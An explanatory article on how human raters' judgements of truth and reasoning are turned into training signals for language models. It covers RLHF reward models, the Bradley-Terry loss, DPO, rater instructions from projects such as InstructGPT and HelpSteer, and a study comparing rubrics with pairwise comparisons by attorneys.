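# Human judgements of logic and fact as a training signal for language models

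## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives the model many facts and a fluent style, but prediction favours likely text, including false statements that many people have written down. Training on good examples only partly helps. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the objective used for this imitation does not distinguish between an invented fact and a badly chosen synonym.

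Developers therefore add a later stage, in which the model answers prompts and its answers are scored. When no program can compute the score, it is usually based on human judgements. The people who judge the answers are called raters (companies also call them "labelers", "annotators" or "evaluators"). Raters can judge whether an answer contradicts itself, whether its claims are true, or which of two answers is better overall. Training usually uses the last kind of judgement, called a preference, so judgements of logic and fact mostly reach the model as part of an overall choice. The standard procedure for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

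### Where the practice came from

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They adapted it to language models mainly between 2020 and 2022. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summary 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the reference summaries, the figure was 43%.

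*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the InstructGPT models also made things up less often than GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%. Truthfulness improved even though the researchers put helpfulness first when they collected training judgements, and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

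Those models are long obsolete, but the reward model at the centre of the method has changed less. *Reward Modeling*, Lambert's chapter in a current textbook on RLHF, still presents the same design as the standard one.

### The procedure, step by step

The process starts with a model that can already follow instructions to some extent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.

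Next, the developers sample several answers to each prompt, which should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in how they write, and Lambert argues in *Preference Data* that judgements of a closely related model's answers are more useful for training, though he concedes that the need for this is not well documented.

Raters then judge the answers, most simply by pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The method appeals largely because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Many pairs within a ranking share an answer, and when the researchers shuffled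 all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They prevented this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch.

The reward model is usually a converted language model. The developers replace the layer that produces token probabilities with a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. They then adjust the whole network until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible.

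The language model changes in response to the judgements only in the last step. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in both OpenAI projects) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, and the 31,000 prompts used for it in InstructGPT had no human labels. However, the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose judgements were in their training data, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

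An approximate score is dangerous to maximise without limit, since the language model may drift towards strange answers that the reward model has never met and scores too highly. Both projects therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 1.2, β is 0.1 and training has made the answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, leaving a reward of 0.90. If training has made the answer 1,000 times as likely, the reward falls to 0.51. After training, the developers can collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the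 cycle.

### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is a single bit of information, and the reward model has to produce a number. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They supposed that each item in a contest has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into the form that reward modelling uses:

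P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the prompt is "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and in what year?" Answer A is "Marie Curie, in 1911". Answer B is "Irène Joliot-Curie, in 1935". Partway through its training, the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% probability that a rater will choose A.

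| Score of A | Score of B | Rater's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | A | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | B | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 101.2 | 100.4 | A | 0.69 | 0.37 |

After the rater chooses, training adjusts the two scores to lower the loss. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the predicted probability of the choice. This is 0.31 if the rater picks A, as predicted, and 0.69 if the rater picks B, so the unexpected choice produces a gradient more than twice as large. If seven of ten raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap that minimizes the loss therefore reflects how often raters choose one answer over the other.

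Some raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Developers mostly discard this and keep only the choice, but Meta used it for Llama 2. The Llama 2 loss subtracts a margin from the score difference, so a strongly preferred answer has to outscore the other by more. If the two answers were rated 5 and 2, giving a margin of 3, the loss in the first row would rise from 0.37 to 2.31. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefit from it.

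Both answers in the example are wrong. Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 and her second in 1911. It is sensible for the rater to pick A, which at least has the right person, but the record shows only that the rater preferred A to B. The record would have the same form if both answers were correct and one were clearer.

The scores can't supply information that is missing from the recorded comparisons. In the last row of the table, both scores are 100 points higher, but the prediction and the loss are unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt would also change neither, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The data determine how far apart the scores of two answers to a prompt should be, but not where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by hand, shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did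 the same with their reference summaries. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above the average human-written example, but no point on the scale separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Lambert acknowledges that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, but maintains that a model can still learn from pairs in which both are wrong. That seems right, within limits. If "Marie Curie, in 1903" had been among the answers, a rater who knew the date would have put it first, and from many thousands of such cases a reward model can learn features that correlate with correctness. This requires that a correct answer is shown and that the rater recognises it. If the rater is mistaken, the judgement still enters the loss in the same way as a correct one.

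### Training on correctness, and training without a reward model

Developers can also train a reward model on correctness directly. An outcome reward model learns from single answers, each labelled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its output is an estimated probability that the answer is correct, so the score has a meaning without comparison to a second answer. In the common version, the model makes this estimate at every token, and every token of an answer receives the same label. Lambert notes that errors of reasoning therefore don't affect the labels unless they make the final answer wrong. For example, if a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, all its tokens are still labelled 1.

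A process reward model learns from step labels, which rate each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). At the end of each step, the model estimates whether that step is correct given the prompt and the earlier steps. A correct step is labelled 1 even if the reasoning it belongs to never reaches a solution.

The kind of model that results depends on the training loss as well as the labels. If developers pair correct solutions with incorrect ones and train with the Bradley-Terry loss, they still get a preference model, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point, even though correctness determined the preferred solution in every pair.

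Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, keeps the comparisons and dispenses with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the penalised reward above, the best possible language model satisfies r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss makes the prompt term cancel, and what remains contains only probabilities from the language model and its starting version:

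loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[ π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

Developers can minimise the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss by ordinary training on a fixed set of response pairs, with no sampling loop. DPO is possible because a term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. The same cancellation removes any absolute standard from the comparisons, so DPO recovers no more information about correctness than a reward model does.

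### Programs and people in 2025 and 2026

In mathematics and code, developers now use verifiable rewards for much of the judging. These are training signals that a program computes without a rater. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the program compares the model's final answer with the reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, it runs the model's code against unit tests. The result replaces the reward model's score in the last step of the procedure. The check is easy to repeat, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. But like an outcome reward model, it passes bad reasoning that reaches the right number, and someone still has to write a correct reference answer or an adequate test.

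Developers also use program checks to build preference data. In mathematics, they can make a pair without a rater by taking a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. For *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o score answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and sorted them by average score into good, normal and bad. They then compared the mathematics and coding answers with the known solutions and moved every wrong one to "bad", whatever its average score.

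People still make the judgements where no such check exists. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists test sets of both kinds for reward models. JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, bases its verdicts on verifiable correctness, while a set on general writing relies on one person's judgement per item. Training data are similarly mixed. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), some of the code comparisons come from programs with deliberately inserted bugs. For general, scientific and multilingual tasks, the same project used HelpSteer3, a public collection in which professional annotators chose between answers and wrote their reasons. An AI model then annotated every pair with criteria and verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pairs where the model's preference contradicted the existing label.

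Price is one reason to use AI judges of this kind instead of human raters. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of human preference data small, and reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

The largest developers disclose little about what they still ask of raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has one short passage on the subject, which says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about the same model for the European Union, lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text. It adds that conversations may enter training when users send feedback with the thumbs buttons. It does not state whether the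 preferences came from people or from other models. Together, the two documents make it likely that Anthropic still trains on human choices, but they do not establish it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is even less informative. OpenAI mentions data that it and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals to represent real knowledge work, and says that it may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. It does not mention ratings or preferences, but we can infer little from this omission because the form is mostly about where providers' data come from and hardly covers how they use the data in training. Neither company gives the number of human judgements in these passages, or the share that concerns facts or reasoning. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

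## Telling raters what counts as consistent, correct and preferable

If developers show a rater two answers and ask only which is better, the rater has to decide alone how much a false date matters compared with a faulty deduction or a clumsy sentence. Raters will weigh these differently, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did so. Written criteria settle such questions in advance. They need careful wording, because a logical answer can still be false, and a correct one can rest on faulty reasoning or luck.

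### Four answers to one question

Take the prompt "How many years after the first Moon landing did the Berlin Wall fall?" The landing was in 1969 and the Wall fell in 1989, so the correct answer is 20. Suppose that a model gives four answers:

- Answer A: the landing was in 1969 and the Wall fell in 1989, so 20 years.
- Answer B: the landing was in 1968 and the Wall fell in 1988, so 20 years.
- Answer C: the landing was in 1969 and the Wall fell in 1991, so 22 years.
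- Answer D: the landing was in 1969 and the Wall fell in 1989, so 22 years.

| Answer | Step valid? | Dates true? | Final answer right? | Every claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Neither | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | One of two | No | No |
| D | No | Both | No | No |

A step is valid if it follows from what comes before, so the subtractions in B and C are valid even though they start from false dates. D has both facts right but subtracts wrongly. A program that only compares final answers would give B full marks.

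The last column causes problems because a conclusion is also a factual claim. If raters judge the truth of every statement, they penalize C twice for one wrong date and record D's subtraction mistake as a factual error. The ratings are cleaner if raters judge truth only for the statements an answer starts from, validity for the steps, and the final answer separately.

Every column favours A or ties it with another answer, so A should win any comparison. The order of the other three depends on which criterion takes priority:

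| Order of priority | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Final answer, then dates | A, B, D, C |
| Dates, then final answer | A, D, C, B |
| Valid step, then final answer, then dates | A, B, C, D |

B and D can each rank second or last, and the first two rules give opposite labels to a comparison between them. Either label is defensible, because B is enough for a user who only wants the number, while a student who copies the dates into an essay is better off with D. Its dates are correct, and anyone can find the error by subtracting.

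### Wording the criteria

| Criterion | Question for the rater | What to disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | If everything before this step were true, would the step follow? Does the answer contradict itself? | Whether the earlier statements are true |
| Factual correctness | Is this statement true of the world? | Whether the rest of the answer agrees with it |
| Preference | Which answer is better, all things considered? | Nothing, but the instructions give an order of priority |

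The "if" in the first question matters most. Without it, a rater who knows that the Wall fell in 1989 may mark C's subtraction as wrong because 22 is wrong.

In many tasks the user supplies the facts, and truth can then be judged by two standards. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses "groundedness" for whether a step is true according to the prompt, and "validity" for whether the inference is sound. Its example is the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965", which is ungrounded if the prompt gives 1955 as the year of his death, and invalid if the earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

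Groundedness also differs from factual correctness. If a user supplies an article that dates the fall of the Wall to 1991 and asks for an answer based on it, C is grounded but false. Such tasks are common. In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT data, 19.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model were labelled "closed domain", meaning that the answer should draw only on the supplied text. Instructions should therefore specify whether raters are to judge against the text or the world, and what to do when the two disagree.

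Plain questions are better for raters than technical terms. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the prompt and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Some use "hallucination" only for unsupported claims, and others also use it for nonsense. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs, which is a narrower meaning than the one raters have had to apply.

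### Instructions from real projects

For *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight raters answered four questions about the steps of model-written solutions:

- Overall correctness: is there any problem with the step? Raters could answer yes or no, or report that they could not evaluate it, for example because they lacked the expertise.
- Mathematical accuracy: is the arithmetic right, regardless of how the solution uses it?
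- Logical consistency: does the step fit with itself, the earlier steps and the prompt? In most cases this means that its conclusion follows.
- Relevance: does the step add information that is useful for solving the problem?

An example from the project shows why it helps to separate these judgements. The problem asks what Mr Benson pays for 12 concert tickets at $40 each, with 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. The solution first works out what somebody else paid, which is irrelevant. It gives the discount as $2 per ticket and then as $0.02, which is a contradiction. It then miscalculates $480 minus $4 as $478, but still ends with the correct total of $476.

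The same questions work less well on the Moon landing answers. The wrong subtraction in D fails three of them (overall correctness, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency), because its result is also a conclusion that doesn't follow. But the false dates in B could pass all four. "1968" involves no arithmetic, contradicts nothing in the prompt and is relevant, so only the question on overall correctness could catch it. Raters were to answer "no" to that question if the step had "any reasoning issue" and "yes" if there was "nothing wrong" with it. This wording is ambiguous for a false date, which is wrong but not obviously a reasoning issue.

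According to *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, less than 2% of the errors that raters marked fell outside mathematical accuracy, logical consistency and relevance. The raters were marking solutions to school arithmetic problems, coin-flip puzzles and yes-or-no commonsense questions. Only the commonsense questions depend much on outside facts, so the 2% figure may not hold for answers full of names and dates.

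The chip maker NVIDIA gave raters broader criteria for its HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had them score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two of these attributes bear on fact and logic:

| Score | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with nothing necessary missing and nothing false or misleading | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
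| 3 | Mostly correct, with a little missing but nothing misleading | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information | Some contradictions, inconsistencies or unclear passages |
| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow |
| 0 | Entirely wrong or irrelevant, or the task not attempted | Incomprehensible |

Correctness covers both truth and completeness. In one example for raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light, and the response only copies the passage's first sentence. The response contains no false statements, but it scores 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. The definition of coherence covers repetition and changes in writing style as well as logic.

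The two scores can still separate truth from logic in clear cases. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), one response to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema blames a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It scores 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence.

By these definitions, A should get 4 for both attributes. B would probably get 4 for coherence but 2 for correctness, because it mixes true and false claims. D would lose points on both, because its wrong subtraction is a mistake and also makes the answer inconsistent. Someone reading the data later can't tell whether a correctness score of 2 came from a false date, a bad calculation or an omission.

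For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added checkboxes that partly solve this. Raters could mark that a response contained incorrect information, irrelevant information or contradictions, or that it lacked key information. But the reward models learned to predict only the five scores, not the causes recorded in the checkboxes.

Another checkbox has two conflicting descriptions. The overview describes it as "Fails to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt", but the detailed version reads "Instruction is based on a false premise". Suppose a user writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, and the response corrects the date before answering. The rater should leave the box empty under the first wording but tick it under the second. An auditor who counted the ticks as errors would penalise some of the best responses.

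### Which criterion wins

Even well-separated criteria can conflict when a rater has to choose between answers. In the InstructGPT project, raters put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For example, an Answer E might give the same dates and result as A and add useful background on both events, but wrongly name Buzz Aldrin as the first person to walk on the Moon. A rater could reasonably choose E under the training priority and A under the evaluation priority. With this design, some training labels will therefore disagree with evaluation results, however careful the raters are.

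Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) use a stricter order in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, a study of how misleading and correct hints in a prompt affect a model's answers. Raters compared two anonymous responses with the reference answer in view. Correctness came first, and length, fluency, politeness and formatting counted only if the responses were tied in correctness and in how they handled the hints. The researchers used the verdicts to audit an automatic scorer, not as training data, but developers could use the same rule when they collect preferences.

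For short questions with one right answer, this order seems the best of those described here. It would rank A above E, however good the background in E. In a long answer with fifty claims, though, one trivial slip could outweigh a large difference in usefulness. Developers can limit this by defining which errors count as serious, such as those that change the result or mislead the user about something they asked.

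The rule also doesn't fully settle how A compares with B. Sun and colleagues had raters judge full responses, while the automatic scorer matched only final answers, yet the two agreed on 94.9% of comparisons. Either few responses resembled B, or the raters, who could see the reference answer, looked mainly at the final answer. If developers want raters to prefer A to B, they should write down that a right answer based on false facts ranks below one based on true facts.

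The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) similarly allow raters to let length decide only if two responses are tied on all other criteria, and to use small typos only to separate responses that look equal. They also assign each fault to one criterion, which makes raters less likely to punish it twice. Padding with irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and leaving out important information counts against correctness. A bullet list where the user asked for a table counts as a failure to follow instructions, which is more serious than a formatting flaw.

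There is some evidence that such guidance works. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Factors close to the HelpSteer attributes appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, style in 5.9%, and similarity to the views in the prompt in 1.4%. The researchers attribute this to having advised raters to focus on substance. The evidence is weak because the analysis did not include raters without the advice, and raters who know that style shouldn't count may leave it out of their reasons even when it sways them.

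Developers can also give raters numerical weights instead of an order of priority. In a study for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), raters received the weights (0.7071, 0.7071), the first for helpfulness, which included correctness, and the second for appropriate length. They chose the answer that better fitted this balance and earned one cent per comparison. The weights are equal, and each is 1/√2 so that together they form a unit vector.

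Weights allow one quality to compensate for another. Suppose one answer deserves 1 for helpfulness and 4 for length, and a second deserves 3 and 1. With both qualities weighted at 0.7071, the totals are 3.54 and 2.83, so the less helpful answer wins. If helpfulness took priority, the second answer would win. Raters in the study had no such scores to add up and had to weigh the two qualities by eye, so it is doubtful that the exact numbers guided them. For facts and logic, an order of priority is easier to follow and audit than weights.

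### Claims that a rater cannot settle

A rater may be unable to confirm a claim yet have no reason to think it false. In HelpSteer2, raters recorded their confidence in the correctness score separately, and chose "Not confident/Unsure" when they couldn't verify key information. This is better than an unflagged guess, but the rater still had to score correctness from 0 to 4. Offering three verdicts on a factual claim would be clearer: supported, contradicted, and not established after a search of a stated length.

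For tasks that required internet access, Wang and colleagues also told raters to rank a response that declined for lack of access above one that made up facts. Without such a rule, raters may reward the invented answer for attempting the task.

Some disputes arise because the question is ambiguous. If a user asks how many years passed between the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, an answer of 23 is defensible because the Soviet probe Luna 9 made a soft landing in 1966, although most users would mean the crewed landing of 1969. Raters need to know whether to judge by the most likely reading or to accept any reasonable reading that the answer states openly. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts were labelled "ambiguous". Where experts disagree, the instructions can ask whether the answer reports the disagreement fairly, since a verdict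 of true or false would mostly record which side the rater takes.

Raters need a reference date for claims that can become outdated. A statement about who holds an office may have been true when the model's training data ended and false when the rater checks it. Developers who want current answers should have raters judge by the date of the user's question. If they want to know only whether the model learned its training material correctly, the date the training data ended is fairer. Developers can also avoid the problem in a test set, as Sun and colleagues did by rejecting items that depended on facts likely to change, but users will still ask about current events.

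### Ties, two wrong answers and no verdict

Raters also need the option not to pick a winner. Sun and colleagues offered four labels: A, B, "Tie", and "Both bad / cannot judge". Over 1,500 comparisons, raters chose "Tie" 36.5% of the time and "Both bad / cannot judge" 8.3% of the time. If they had been forced to pick a winner, almost 45% of the choices would have had no good basis, and many would probably have been based on style.

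The combined last label covers both a rater who knows the dates and is confident that C and D are both wrong, and a rater who doesn't know the dates and so can't judge either answer. This difference matters for training. Sun and colleagues counted both situations, along with ties, as half a win for each side in their correlation analysis, which was harmless in an audit of system rankings.

It would do more harm in training. If developers enter half a win for each answer into the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. That is appropriate for a real tie, but for C and D it leaves out the fact that both are wrong. When a rater couldn't judge, it counts that as evidence that the answers are equally good.

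Developers should therefore use separate labels for ties, pairs in which both answers are wrong, and pairs the rater cannot judge. They can use ties unchanged. When both answers are wrong, they can record each as wrong and ask for a correct answer to pair with them. When the rater cannot judge, they should pass the item to someone with the right knowledge or leave it out. Since a tie is also the easiest label to give, it helps to ask for a confidence rating with each verdict, as Sun and colleagues did on a scale from 1 to 3.

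### One overall verdict or several

A single overall verdict is quick to collect, and it can capture qualities that nobody thought to list. In the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness scores. Some of the remaining 27% is surely noise, but some may reflect qualities that those four attributes miss.

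The main argument for rating attributes separately is that developers can trace what went wrong. Wang and colleagues warned that a model trained only on overall preferences may learn that long answers are good, because helpful answers are often long. A separate verbosity score lets the reward model distinguish length from helpfulness. Developers can also change their priorities without collecting new ratings. To evaluate one HelpSteer2 reward model, Wang and colleagues combined its five scores with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. They found these weights by a search, and could have chosen others.

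Asking for more detailed judgements makes more work for raters. For every HelpSteer2 response, they gave five scores and a safety verdict, stated their confidence, and considered seven checkboxes. The researchers cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two, partly to reduce this workload.

Scores for separate attributes may also be closely related. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so either score predicts about 89% of the variance in the other. Correctness may be most of what makes an answer helpful, or raters may have formed one impression and used it for both scores, a habit other studies have found evidence of. Coherence, the attribute closest to logic, averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room to distinguish between answers.

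For logic and fact, separate verdicts still seem worth collecting if the list is short. Four would be enough: the truth of the starting facts, the validity of each step, the final answer, and an overall preference for everything else. Some projects give logic and sourcing to raters as separate tasks. With these four verdicts, the records for B, C and D all differ. If raters record only that they preferred A, the three comparisons look identical.

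## Choosing how whole answers are judged: ratings, comparisons and rubrics

Besides setting criteria, developers have to decide how raters will judge each answer. A rater can score an answer on its own, check it against a list of requirements, compare it with another answer, or rank several. Each method records a different part of the rater's judgement.

Answers C and D from the Moon landing example show how much information can be lost. C gets one date wrong and D subtracts wrongly, so both conclude that 22 years passed instead of 20.

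| Form | What the rater does | Likely record for C and D | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each answer on a fixed scale | Correctness 2 out of 4 for both | The reward model learns to predict the score |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better answer | D beats C | The reward model learns to score D above C |
| Comparison with strength | Picks the better answer and says by how much | D is slightly better | As above, but clear preferences can count for more |
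| Ranking | Orders several answers | A, B, D, C | Developers split the ranking into pairs |
| Rubric | Marks each criterion as met or not | Each meets two of four criteria | The weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward |

### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

A reward model usually learns ratings by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If it predicts 3 for answer D and the rater gave 2, the loss is 1, and training lowers the prediction. Two poor answers therefore both get low scores. The simplest rating is a thumbs-down, and Lambert notes that some algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train directly on such labels without pairing the answers.

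Ratings are coarse, so they can miss a preference between two answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored answers from 0 to 4 and then compared them. They consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, but in the researchers' early experiments, such pairs trained worse reward models than direct comparisons did.

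In the comparisons, raters chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. They could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. One way to use the strength of a preference is the margin that Meta tried for Llama 2. The researchers also tried multiplying the loss by the strength m, which runs from 1 to 3:

loss = −m · log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

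A "much better" pair then counts as much as three identical "slightly better" pairs, but the formula doesn't require any particular gap between the scores.

Because the same raters had judged the same answers in both forms, the researchers could compare the forms fairly. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a known better answer:

| Training data and loss | Accuracy on RewardBench |
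|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons with a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

The differences are small, and the first four rows give little reason to prefer either form. The last row suggests that ratings and comparisons contain somewhat different information.

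Rankings save reading time, which is why the InstructGPT project used them, but they don't show how much better one answer is than the next. In the order A, B, D, C, the step from B to D separates a right conclusion from a wrong one, but it looks the same as the step from D to C. Ranking also requires the rater to keep several answers in mind, which is harder when the answers are long.

### When both answers are wrong

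Suppose a rater has to choose between C and D, and picks D for its correct dates. If the reward model had given both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69, and training raises D's score relative to C's. The reward model learns something useful about dates but almost nothing about the conclusion, because both answers end in 22 and any effect of that number on their scores largely cancels out of the difference. Whichever answer the rater picks, the record marks it as the winner without showing that it is wrong.

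The simplest remedy is to have raters mark correctness separately. The rater picks D and also marks both answers as wrong. Developers can then drop the pair from preference training, or keep it and also use the marks to train an outcome reward model. They can also count how many of the chosen answers are wrong, which they can't do from comparisons alone.

Another remedy is a "both wrong" option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* offered one, worded "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers excluded these verdicts from training, which kept bad winners out of the data but also discarded the information that both answers failed. A rater might not use the option for C and D anyway, since each is partly right. For factual questions, the instructions should therefore tell raters to choose it whenever both final answers are wrong, regardless of overall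 quality.

A rewritten answer gives the most information but takes the most work. In D, the rater only has to change 22 to 20. Developers can then pair the corrected answer with the original, and because only one number differs, the comparison isolates the mistake. They can also use the corrected answer as a demonstration. C is harder to repair because the rater has to know or look up the date. If a rater rewrites a long answer from scratch, the two versions will differ in style as well as truth, and the reward model may learn to favour the rater's style.

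### Comparisons and rubrics in the hands of lawyers

Researchers can also test which form raters use more accurately. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising US attorneys in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. In one task, the attorney's client needs an email about what a merger agreement forbids before closing. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for required content and deductions for faults such as invented material.

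A legal memo has no answer key, so the researchers set the quality levels in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" documents for each task, with 50 versions at each level. Each prompt specified the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

The raters were 51 attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one document at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

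| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order (win rate) | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling the attorneys' verdicts, which is why it is so much higher than the win rate. A single comparison went against the intended order a third of the time, but if each attorney picks the intended document two times out of three, a dozen attorneys will usually produce the right majority. Pooling can't help the rubrics in the same way, because more scores only give a more precise estimate of what a rubric measures, which may not be the quality that the researchers varied.

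Scores on the individual criteria explain why the rubric totals separated the documents so poorly. Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on each criterion that awarded points, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent documents got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the attorneys' rankings.

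Comparisons also beat rubrics when eight AI models did the judging. Among attorneys, the gap in win rate was smallest for those with at least 20 years' experience (0.557 against 0.506).

It is less clear how far the result applies outside the experiment. The prompts moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. Yang and colleagues also tested documents with mixed qualities, and comparisons still did better (0.58 against 0.45), but GPT-5.4 judged these documents instead of attorneys. The prompts may also have left traces of style that attorneys could recognise without checking the law. Better rubrics might also have narrowed the gap. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, but most of these concerned completeness.

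Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the document intended to be better was also longer. A rater who always chose the longer document would have done far better than the attorneys.

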